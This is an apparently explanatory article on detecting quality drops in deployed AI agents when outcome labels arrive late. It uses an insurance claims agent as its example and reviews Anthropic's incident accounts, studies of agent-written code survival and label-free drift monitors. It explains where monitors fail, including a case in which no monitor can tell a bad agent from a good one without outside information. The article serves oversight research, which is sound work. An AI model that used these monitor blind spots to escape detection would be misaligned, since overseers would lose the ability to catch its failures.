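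The curve also treats all silent claims of the same age alike, though some are silent because the agent was right and others because the customer hasn't complained yet. Online advertisers have the same difficulty. They want to know which clicks lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, but some conversions come weeks after the click.

Chapelle (2014) studied display advertising, where conversions could take up to a month. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* adds a model of the delay to the usual model of whether a conversion happens. If a user hasn't bought anything, the delay model helps decide whether enough time has passed to count that user as a "no". According to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), the delay model assumes an exponential distribution and is needed only during training.

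For the insurer, let p be the probability that a claim contains an error that someone will eventually report, and let λ be the rate at which such errors surface. The probability that the insurer knows of an error after t days is

p × (1 − e^(−λt))

and the probability that a claim still silent after t days contains an error yet to surface is

p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt))

If p is 5% and errors take 59 days on average to surface, the insurer knows of 40% of them by day 30, as before. A claim with no reported error by day 30 then has a 3.1% chance of containing one that someone will report later. If there is still no report by day 120, the chance falls to 0.7%. The analyst can therefore count each claim without a report as 3.1% of an error on day 30, and less as time passes, instead of counting it as correct or discarding it.

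*Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) relaxes the earlier assumption about the delay by sorting delays into one-day bins and predicting the bin from user, item and context features. It puts all delays beyond a cut-off in one last bin, on the grounds that few conversions come so late. That would be a poor choice for an insurer if its costliest errors are the ones that reach an ombudsman after six months.

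*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes another approach, which doesn't model the delay. Systems label each click "no" immediately and add a duplicate labeled "yes" if a purchase follows. The paper describes a trade-off between accurate labels and fresh data, which a monitor also faces.

These models come from advertising, where purchases are plentiful and easy to recognise. A new version of an agent provides less evidence. In the first days after release, λt is small and p × (1 − e^(−λt)) is close to p × λ × t, so early reports can be used to estimate only the product of p and λ. A version that makes twice as many errors gives almost the same early count as one whose errors surface twice as fast. To estimate p and λ separately, the model needs either a delay pattern that has stayed the same since the last version or enough time for the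 reports to taper off.

### Two falls in quality at Anthropic

Anthropic has published accounts, with dates, of two periods in which its products got worse. The delays in these cases were shorter than the insurer's, because users of a chatbot or coding agent often see a bad answer immediately. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to products including Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

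| Fault | Start | How it came to light | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | User reports from early August; investigation from late August | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in output | 25 August 2025 | The same investigation | 2 September | 8 |
| Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | The same investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–18 |
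| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | User reports soon after the change | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle | 26 March 2026 | User reports; over a week to confirm the cause | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | A broader evaluation during the investigation | 20 April | 4 |

The longest of the 2025 faults at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If 5% of requests had already been failing and the fault had made every request it affected fail, the overall error rate would have risen to just under 5.8%. The test from the start of this section would need about 7,500 labels to detect that increase.

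On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. On the same assumptions, a few dozen labels would be enough to detect a fault of that size. Anthropic reports that complaints spiked on 29 August, but that it didn't immediately connect them with the change.

An average over all requests also did not show how the damage was spread across users. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one misrouted message. Counting affected users instead of affected requests would have given a monitor a stronger signal.

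Anthropic used benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups first, and it gives several reasons why these failed. The evaluations were noisy and missed what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

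Early complaints were hard to tell from the usual grumbling. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about a fault that Anthropic caught quickly, a software rollout that degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, before the company reversed it.

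Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems before the 2026 episode, but it still took 34 days to reverse the reduction in Claude Code's default reasoning. The delay was partly due to misjudgement rather than a failure to measure. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company thought this was a good trade-off until enough users disagreed.

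The loss of earlier reasoning is a clearer case of a fault that testing missed. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change that introduced the bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which short tests rarely include, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

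Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the limit on the length of answers. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. If a model normally passes 70% of the tasks in an evaluation, the one-sided test above needs about 2,000 tasks to detect a drop of three percentage points. The four days to repair make the company's monitoring look better than it was, because engineers were already looking for the causes of the earlier complaints.

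New releases complicated the search. The repair of 10 April came in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, and the last repair came ten days later in version 2.1.116. Anthropic writes that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Before Anthropic explained the decline, several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

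Both accounts come from the company whose products failed, and they cover only faults that someone eventually found. Even so, they suggest that a short label delay doesn't guarantee quick detection. Users could see many of the bad answers within seconds, but two of the six faults still lasted a month or more. A similar fault at the insurer would probably last longer, because underpaid customers may not discover an error for months.

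After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said that when a change might make its models less capable, it would release the change more gradually, test it on a broader set of evaluations and add a soak period, in which the change runs for a while before it reaches everyone. A two-week soak period could expose a coding agent that forgets its own reasoning, but it would produce no labels for an agent whose outcomes take 90 days.

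## What have later outcomes shown about code written by agents?

Coding has the best public record of later outcomes of any task that agents do. Open-source projects keep every version of every file, with the date and author of each change, so anyone can look up what happened to a line that an agent wrote a year ago. Insurers, by contrast, keep their records of appeals and rulings private.

Suppose the insurer's engineers also use a coding agent, which adds 60 lines to the tool that estimates repair costs. The agent submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that engineers can discuss before merging it into the main version of the software. Over the following months, the lines receive several quality labels.

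| Event | When | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | After four minutes | Whether the tests check the right things |
| A reviewer merges the code | The next day | Whether the reviewer missed a fault |
| A colleague rewrites 12 of the lines | After five weeks | Whether the lines were wrong or the tool had to cover a new kind of floor |
| Someone finds a security hole that exposes customers' files | After seven months | Who else had found it before |

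A monitor could chart test results and merges within days. Rewrites and faults take much longer to appear, and many lines of code are never rewritten and never show a fault.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source repositories. An automated grader runs tests on an agent's patch, its proposed change to the code, and counts the issue as solved if the tests pass. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares the grader's results with the judgment of the people who maintain the code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

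Four maintainers from three of the repositories reviewed 296 patches written by agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The agents ran five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from whom.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 35 percentage points below the grader's before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

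The adjustment is sensible but imprecise because it relies on 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the issue. Those that didn't fix the issue should worry a monitoring team most, because they had passed the tests and so were labeled good.

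Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. To look for such errors, METR gave maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. It found wrongly rejected solutions for only one issue, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 18%.

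The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the reviewer's comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects usually run. Newer models may well do better, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate for an agent released this autumn. The gap may also not be constant, in which case a team could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but this difference is only weakly significant and mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release.

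### How long merged code lasts

Reviewers judge code before anyone has used it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined how long code lasted after it was merged. The study used pull requests from 215 GitHub repositories with contributions from both agents and people. Its main analysis tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until a later change altered or deleted each line, or until the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up, and lines that remained untouched were treated as censored.

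They report their results as hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that somebody changes a line today if nobody has changed it before. Suppose developers change 10 of every 10,000 untouched human lines in a day, but only 7.5 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines. The hazard ratio is then 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer, and a ratio above 1 means that developers change them sooner. If the ratio stays constant over time,

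share of agent lines still unchanged = (share of human lines still unchanged)^(hazard ratio)

When 70% of the human lines are still unchanged, a hazard ratio of 0.75 gives 0.70^0.75, or about 77%, for the agent's lines.

| Author of the code | Pull requests | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Lines changed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 489 | 0.75 (0.59–0.94) | 22.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 491 | 0.69 (0.57–0.84) | 24.4% |
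| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 (0.91–3.60) | 35.0% |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 (0.81–3.41) | 30.5% |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 (0.82–1.11) | 38.0% |
| People | 1,327 | – | 34.5% |

Each ratio compares lines within the same repository, so an agent doesn't score worse merely because its users work on projects where all code is replaced quickly. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. Only code from Copilot and Codex clearly differs from code written by people, and it lasts longer. Cursor and Claude Code contributed too few pull requests to draw a conclusion.

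For all agents together, the ratio is 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request counts equally. When every line counts equally, the ratio is 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), and the difference is no longer significant. For the four agents other than Devin, the ratio rises only from 0.76 to 0.80, but its interval now extends to 1.07. Much of the change is a loss of precision, because a few enormous pull requests, including one with 42% of Devin's lines, dominate the results when lines are weighted equally.

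Both weightings are valid, since one describes a typical contribution and the other a typical line. The insurer has the same choice between errors per claim and errors per dollar paid, and one mishandled claim for a factory fire could make the two rates diverge.

The difference also took time to appear. In the first 14 days after a merge, developers changed agent and human lines at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 1.01. The ratio fell to 0.85 between day 14 and day 90 and to 0.65 after that. A team that measured only the first two weeks, as one widely quoted industry report on AI-assisted code does, would have missed the difference.

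Part of the late difference may be due to when the pull requests were merged. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for the four agents other than Devin and 9 April for humans, so the later months of follow-up cover different periods in each project's history. When Rahman and colleagues compared these four agents with people in the same repository and month, the ratio was 0.96. However, few months had merges from both, and the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.24.

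### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much their earlier result depended on their choices of method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* varies how software tracks a line through later versions, what counts as a change, and whether the unit counted is a line, a block of lines or a pull request. It also compares code both within repositories and across all of them. The combinations give 88 analyses. Half concern Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks. The other half concern the four agents that a developer directs and supervises.

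The result for the supervised agents is fairly stable. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and showed no significant difference in 19. In the remaining analysis, developers changed the agents' code sooner, but its tracking method follows line numbers, so it counts moved lines as changed. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes it reported were real.

Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" at random 500 times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many results in favour of the supervised agents as the real labels did. Copilot accounts for most of the effect. In the comparison of individual agents within repositories, it is the only one whose interval excludes 1.

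The conclusion about how Devin's code compares with human code depends on the method used to compute uncertainty. The table shows the 22 analyses that compare the two across all repositories.

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code lasts longer | No significant difference | Developers change it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines are independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines in the same pull request may change together | 0 | 13 | 9 |
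| Lines in the same repository may change together | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Lines in a repository often change together. If a developer reformats a 300-line file, the data contain 300 changes that came from one decision. Treating them as 300 independent observations makes the results look far more certain than they are.

In one of the analyses, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90. The confidence interval is 0.88 to 0.91 if all lines are treated as independent, but 0.43 to 1.89 if lines in the same repository may change together. Only the wider interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is nearly 50 times larger. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of observations, the 466,000 lines in this comparison carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

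The choice of unit changes the estimate itself. Devin's ratio is 0.90 when each line counts once, 1.19 when each pull request does and 1.56 when each block does. Its largest pull request added 36,537 lines, and developers had changed only 4.8% of them by the end of 2025. Counting by line gives this pull request as much weight as hundreds of smaller ones that had a larger share of their lines changed.

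These data are too limited to show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contain both, and a comparison within them could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than 0.32 times or more than 3.13 times the human rate. It could therefore miss a rate twice as high as the human one.

An insurer's monitor can have the same problem. The test in the previous section needed 554 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, assuming the labels are independent. If a court ruling overturns 40 similar decisions in a week, the monitor receives 40 labels, but the insurer has learned of only one mistake.

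### Studies that disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a less favourable result. They studied 182 open-source repositories with sustained agent activity, from May 2025 to May 2026, and sorted each later change by purpose. Overall, developers changed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But they made corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, at a higher rate to agent-written lines (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

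This is the more worrying kind of change, but it would be hard to detect through monitoring. The test from the previous section would need about 1,600 independent lines, each half a year old, to detect a rise from 2.7% to 4.0%. An agent can write that many lines in a day, but they would not be independent. A few bug fixes would determine the result, so the test would need many more lines.

Xia and Miller also found large differences between projects. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, developers tended to change agent code sooner relative to human code. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This evidence is weak because the interval barely excludes no effect, and the model's six project characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation.

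Rahman and colleagues re-ran the designs of five studies on their own data: those by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Sawada and colleagues. The table is based on Rahman and colleagues' summary.

| Study | Published result | Result of the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | No overall difference, but more corrective changes to agent code | No overall difference; the corrective result depends on how software classifies changes |
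| Popescu and colleagues | Over three weeks, human contributions stay intact more often than those of every agent studied | Claude Code and Devin lines again last less well than human lines; within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Kraishan | Over 90 days, developers rework Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code contributions less than human ones | Copilot again does better; no agent differs once the analysis allows for the repository |
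| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Within 30 days, agents' pull requests more often need a fix | Not comparable, because the re-run counts any change |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance of files that agents created | 88% |

The re-runs only approximate the original studies and use a different set of projects, so they can't refute them. For corrective changes, they arguably give Xia and Miller some support. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when keyword rules classified the changes and 1.37 when language models did. Neither ratio is statistically significant, but the language models agreed with human judgments much better than the keyword rules did, and their ratio is above 1, like the published 1.49.

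Xia and Miller's own classifier, which uses rules first and a language model for unclear cases, also did well when checked against 100 changes that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Their evidence for extra bug fixes is therefore stronger than it appears from the re-run alone. But they pool all agents, so a team can't tell from their results whether its own agent has the problem.

Every study that compares agents' code with people's probably understates the difference, because crediting code to the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests credited to agents and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% of them. Code credited to people may also contain undeclared work by agents.

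### Why a change to the code is an ambiguous label

Developers change code to fix faults, to extend it because it is useful, or to adapt it to changes elsewhere in the project. Only faults reflect badly on the agent's work. The 12 rewritten lines in the insurer's repair-cost tool might be a sign of success, if the tool worked well enough on kitchen floors for the company to extend it to roofs.

A line that nobody changes is also hard to interpret. It may work perfectly, it may belong to a feature that nobody uses, or it may have a fault that nobody has found yet. A monitor that treated long survival as a sign of quality would give an agent credit for code that nobody uses or checks.

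Software can easily misclassify a code change, as one case from Rahman and colleagues' data shows. A developer submitted an edit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It changed 128 lines that Devin had written, and almost all the changes were to formatting. Keyword rules classified the edit as a defect repair because its title begins with "fix", while two of three language models classified it as an improvement. Across the whole dataset, 19% of the edits to a line's content changed only spaces.

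Keyword rules for labelling why code was changed agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language models reached about 0.70. Two people who labelled the same 100 changes agreed at 0.68, so even careful readers often differ on the reason for a change. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimate that roughly a quarter of the changes repaired a defect, both for agent code and for human code.

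The estimate by Rahman and colleagues conflicts with Xia and Miller's finding that bug fixes made up a larger share of changes to agent code than to human code. But the overall mix of changes in Xia and Miller's data differed only slightly between agent and human code, and Rahman and colleagues could have missed a difference of a few percentage points because their estimates are uncertain by three to five points either way. The share of changes that are bug fixes also depends on how often developers change the code for other reasons. To compare agents, an analyst needs the number of repairs per line written, with the same follow-up time for each agent.

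An early edit may also be part of the original task. Devin typically edited its own code 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20 of these edits, 14 continued the original task or started the next in a series of similar tasks. Copilot edited its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of 20 sampled edits were later maintenance. A monitor that counted every edit in the first week as a failure would penalise an agent that delivers its work in stages.

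A stricter label avoids much of this ambiguity. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only later pull requests that they had verified as fixes, and found such a fix within 30 days for 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of human ones. Verifying each case takes extra work, and the 30-day window misses any fault that surfaces later.

Line tracking can miss repairs. If an agent's code doesn't check that an invoice total is positive, a developer can fix the fault by adding one line and leaving the agent's lines unchanged. The record would show a repair to the file, but every line the agent wrote would still count as surviving.

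### Security holes

A security hole can go unnoticed for longer than an ordinary bug, because the software keeps working for everyone who doesn't exploit it. Xia and Miller looked for early signs of such holes by running scanners on the changed files before and after each contribution. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For the outside software packages the code depends on, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.15.

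These labels date from the day of the merge. A scanner recognises only known patterns, so it misses new kinds of vulnerability, and it also raises some false alarms. The later evidence is less clear. Developers applied security fixes to agent lines at 1.20 times the rate for human lines, but the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.75. Agent code could therefore be safer than human code or considerably less safe, and most of the vulnerabilities may not have been found yet.

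Xia and Miller did not measure how long the flaws remained undiscovered. The date of a fix gives only an upper limit, because someone may have reported the flaw weeks before a developer repaired it. To measure the delay, a researcher would have to match each report to the contribution that introduced the flaw, and keep tracking code in which no flaw has been found. Even then, the most recent agents would be almost unmeasured, because code merged in May 2026, the last month of the study, had been in use for less than a month when observation stopped.

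## What can a monitor detect without any quality labels?

By evening, the insurer already has the task, the agent's output and the log of every step for each of the day's 400 claims. Analysts can search these records for signs of a fall in quality, but each method relies on an assumption about the verdicts that haven't arrived.

### Comparing new tasks with old ones

The most common approach looks for input drift. The analyst chooses a reference period in which the agent worked well, sorts its tasks into groups, and compares each group's share with its share in recent work. Financial firms often summarise the difference in the population stability index, or PSI:

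PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. According to Solozobov, firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this threshold has no theoretical basis.

The storm described in the first section raised the share of roof claims from 10% to 40%, which gives a PSI of 0.12 (pipes) + 0.42 (roofs) = 0.54. The table also covers the spring of the court ruling and an unusually dry month with hardly any roof claims.

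| Period | Pipes / roofs | PSI | Alarm at 0.2 | Agent's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% / 10% | 0 | – | 4% |
| After the storm | 60% / 40% | 0.54 | Yes | 7% |
| After the court ruling | 90% / 10% | 0 | No | 7% |
| Dry month | 99% / 1% | 0.22 | Yes | 3.1% |

The index does not detect the court ruling because the mix of claims is the same as before. In the dry month it raises an alarm even though the agent's error rate has fallen. The insurer then has to investigate, and may replace a version of the agent that works well.

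For a continuous measure such as invoice size, an analyst can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tried this test and the PSI on eight public datasets, in rolling windows of 50 cases. Both easily found shifts in the data, but they failed to detect when the model's performance fell and gave too many false alarms. The small windows may partly explain this. If an analyst sorts 50 claims into ten equally common types, chance alone produces an average PSI of nearly 0.2.

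More data would reduce the noise, but the alarms for harmless changes would remain. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the smallest drop distinguishable from chance with 1,280 cases. In one of its datasets, on people's incomes, the inputs changed substantially and the model became more accurate. The threshold is lenient, though. A shift that doubled an agent's error rate from 4% to 8% would count as harmless.

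An agent's inputs are mostly text, so the analyst has to turn them into numbers, such as a code for the type of claim, the length of the letter or a language model's numerical summary of its meaning. Testing each additional number adds another chance of a false alarm. With 52 separate tests a day at the 5% level, an analyst should expect two or three alarms a day on average when nothing has changed.

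### Following the agent's behaviour

The log records how many steps the agent takes, how often it retries a tool, how long its answers are and how often it hands a case to a person. A monitor can plot each of these on the control chart from the first section, adding a new point every evening. If the claims agent normally hands 5% of its 400 daily claims to an adjuster, the upper limit is about 8.3%. An evening with 36 handovers, or 9%, triggers an alarm.

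The agent may be struggling with a new kind of claim, or a manager may have told it to hand over everything above $2,000. Solozobov describes the same weakness in reviews, complaints and staff overrides, which also respond to policy, season and staffing. These signals can take days or weeks to appear, but they can reveal harm that changes in the inputs would not.

Behavioural measures are well suited to the problem Lyu and colleagues describe, in which a supplier's update changes how an agent plans and uses its tools. The inputs look the same as before, but the number of steps may change on the first day. Such a change doesn't show whether the work has got worse. When Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning in March 2026, a chart of reasoning length would have shown the drop immediately, but the engineers had made that change deliberately and needed to know whether users' work suffered.

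Even a simple behaviour can be hard to identify from a log. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They tested eight models, running each up to 1,000 times (500 problems, each tried twice with different calculator faults). Because they knew what the calculator should have returned, they could compare the agents' behaviour with the labels that software derived from the logs.

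The software counted a re-check when an agent sent the same calculation to the tool again. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6. The software recorded no re-check, although the agent had avoided the error. Depending on the model, agents silently replaced the wrong value like this in 10% to 85% of the faults whose effects the software could trace. An agent stuck in a loop, on the other hand, would repeat its calls and appear to be checking its work. The automatic re-check labels agreed with human review at a kappa of only 0.29.

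Whether models re-checked the calculator also depended on the task. Several did on arithmetic, but none did on a set of chemistry questions. A monitor that tracks re-checks could therefore raise an alarm when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent is as reliable as before on each kind of task.

Some measures reflect the surrounding software as much as the agent. In a pilot with 30 problems, one model solved 20 and reached a step limit before finishing each of the other ten. Raising the limit might reduce the number of unfinished runs without improving the model. The pilot used short laboratory tasks with known answers. The insurer's logs would be harder to interpret, because the insurer doesn't know what its cost tool should have returned.

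### Comparing two models' decisions

The insurer could have a second agent, built on another supplier's model, decide whether to pay or refuse each claim. If every claim has one right decision, at least one agent is wrong whenever they disagree, so

first agent's error rate + second agent's error rate ≥ share of claims on which they disagree

Suppose disagreement rises from 6% to 14%. At least one of the agents must now be wrong on 7% of claims or more. The insurer can't tell which one without checking some of the claims, and the second agent may be the one that got worse.

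Low disagreement is much less informative. Two agents that both refuse slow leaks after the court ruling will agree as often as before. A model judge that doesn't know about the ruling will probably approve the refusals too. The method works best when the models make different mistakes, which is less likely if they learned from similar data.

Solozobov rates disagreement between models as a moderately good signal for every type of drift, including concept drift. These ratings are the researcher's judgment, and the experiment described below did not test this method. Running a second agent on every claim could double the cost of the work, but the insurer could run it on only a random tenth of them.

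### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model attaches a probability of being right to each decision, an analyst can estimate its accuracy by averaging those probabilities:

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the model's confidence in decision i and n is the number of decisions. Suppose the claims agent has made five decisions.

| Claim | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
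| Burst pipe | Pay | 0.95 |
| Slow leak under a sink | Refuse | 0.90 |
| Roof after a storm | Pay | 0.85 |
| Slow leak behind a wall | Refuse | 0.70 |
| Stained ceiling | Pay | 0.60 |

The confidences add up to 4.00, so the estimated accuracy is 4.00 / 5 = 80%.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025) that a model's average confidence matches its share of right decisions in the long run if its confidences are calibrated. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the decisions to which it gives a confidence of 0.90, and likewise at every other level. Since the share of right decisions then equals the confidence at every level, the overall share must equal the average confidence.

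The estimate also has a margin of error. If the decisions are independent, its standard error is

√( s₁(1 − s₁) + … + sₙ(1 − sₙ) ) / n

For the five claims this is 17 percentage points, so we can learn little about that particular batch from the 80% estimate. For 500 claims with the same mix of confidences, it is 1.7 points.

The same figures can give a separate estimate for each kind of mistake. For example, the expected number of wrong refusals among the agent's two refusals is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends the method in this way to precision and recall, which are more useful than accuracy when errors are rare or some errors are more serious than others.

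Suppose the court rules that policies must cover slow leaks, and the agent doesn't know. Both refusals are then wrong, and the expected number of right decisions falls to 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.40, or 48%. The agent's confidences haven't changed, so the estimated accuracy is still 80%.

The estimate can also fail without concept drift. In one experiment, Kivimäki and colleagues generated cases with two input features and a yes-or-no label that depended on the distance from a circle. They trained seven kinds of model on a mix in which 80% of cases were easy, then lowered that share in steps to 40%. The probability of each label for a given input stayed the same. They drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases for each mix and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

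| Model | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, hardest mix | Average error of the estimate, hardest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 points |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 84.4% | 1.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 80.1% | 51.8% | 26.8 points |

All three estimates use confidences calibrated on the original mix. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the estimate closely followed the fall in accuracy. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary between yes and no, so it couldn't represent the circle. Its confidences matched its accuracy almost perfectly on the original mix, but on the hardest mix the estimate was still near 79% while the model did little better than chance.

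In this experiment, the error of the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the calibration error across models and mixes. But measuring the calibration error on new work takes labels. Before they arrive, an analyst who saw an estimate of 79% couldn't tell whether the model was stable or had collapsed.

This study used only synthetic data, and two of the researchers work at NannyML, whose monitoring software already uses the method. However, the researchers acknowledge its limits and advise against relying on it where concept drift is likely.

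The method is also difficult to use on an agent because a letter to a customer doesn't come with a probability of being right. Kivimäki and colleagues note that a second model can supply confidence scores for almost any system if someone has defined what counts as correct. The insurer would have to train the second model on old labeled claims and hope that its scores remain accurate for new ones.

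### Looking only for harmful changes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to avoid alarms for harmless changes by predicting where the errors are. Their method has four steps:

- Train an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the inputs how wrong the first model will be.
- Use labelled cases to set a threshold that separates cases with large predicted errors from the rest.
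- Count the share of new cases above the threshold.
- Raise an alarm if this share exceeds the normal rate of large errors by more than an agreed tolerance and a margin for chance.

The margin accounts for repeated checks, as the sequential test with the running score does. The error estimator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually ranks the worst cases above the others. In experiments on four public datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The method still flagged 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

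The insurer's error estimator would learn that roof claims are risky, so it would react to the storm but not to the dry month. However, its guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong flags don't become more common than they were in the labelled data. If an update has made the agent as good at roof claims as at pipe claims, the next storm will bring many more flagged claims without more errors, and the monitor will raise a false alarm.

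This assumption protects only against false alarms. The estimator can detect a fall in quality only if the new errors also occur among the kinds of claims it flags. Because it uses only the inputs, it will flag slow leaks as rarely after the court ruling as before.

The researchers designed those experiments to suit the method. They removed most of one group of cases from the training data, so that the model did badly on that group, and then gradually brought the group back. The paper also reports good results on natural shifts between places and over time, which are harder to arrange in the method's favour.

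*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another method, D3M, with a mathematical guarantee that it detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones. This guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data change.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that in world A, insurance policies exclude slow leaks, so the agent is right to refuse claims for them, and its overall error rate is 4%. In world B, the court has just ruled that policies must cover slow leaks, so the same refusals are now errors and the overall rate is 7%. In both worlds, customers send the same files, and the agent takes the same steps, reports the same confidence levels and writes the same letters.

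Call everything that the monitor records D. Since D has the same distribution in both worlds, any rule that turns D into an alarm must have the same chance of raising one:

P(alarm in world B) = P(alarm in world A)

An alarm in world A is a false alarm. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the fall in world B, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Neither more data nor a better algorithm helps. A second model given only the same files doesn't help either, because its answers will also be the same in both worlds.

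To do better, a method has to either assume that the two worlds would look different in some way or use information from outside the records, such as a law report. Each of the methods above makes its own assumption.

| Method | What must hold for it to detect a fall in quality |
|---|---|
| Comparing inputs | The fall comes with a visible change in the tasks |
| Following behaviour | Bad work leaves different traces in the log from good work |
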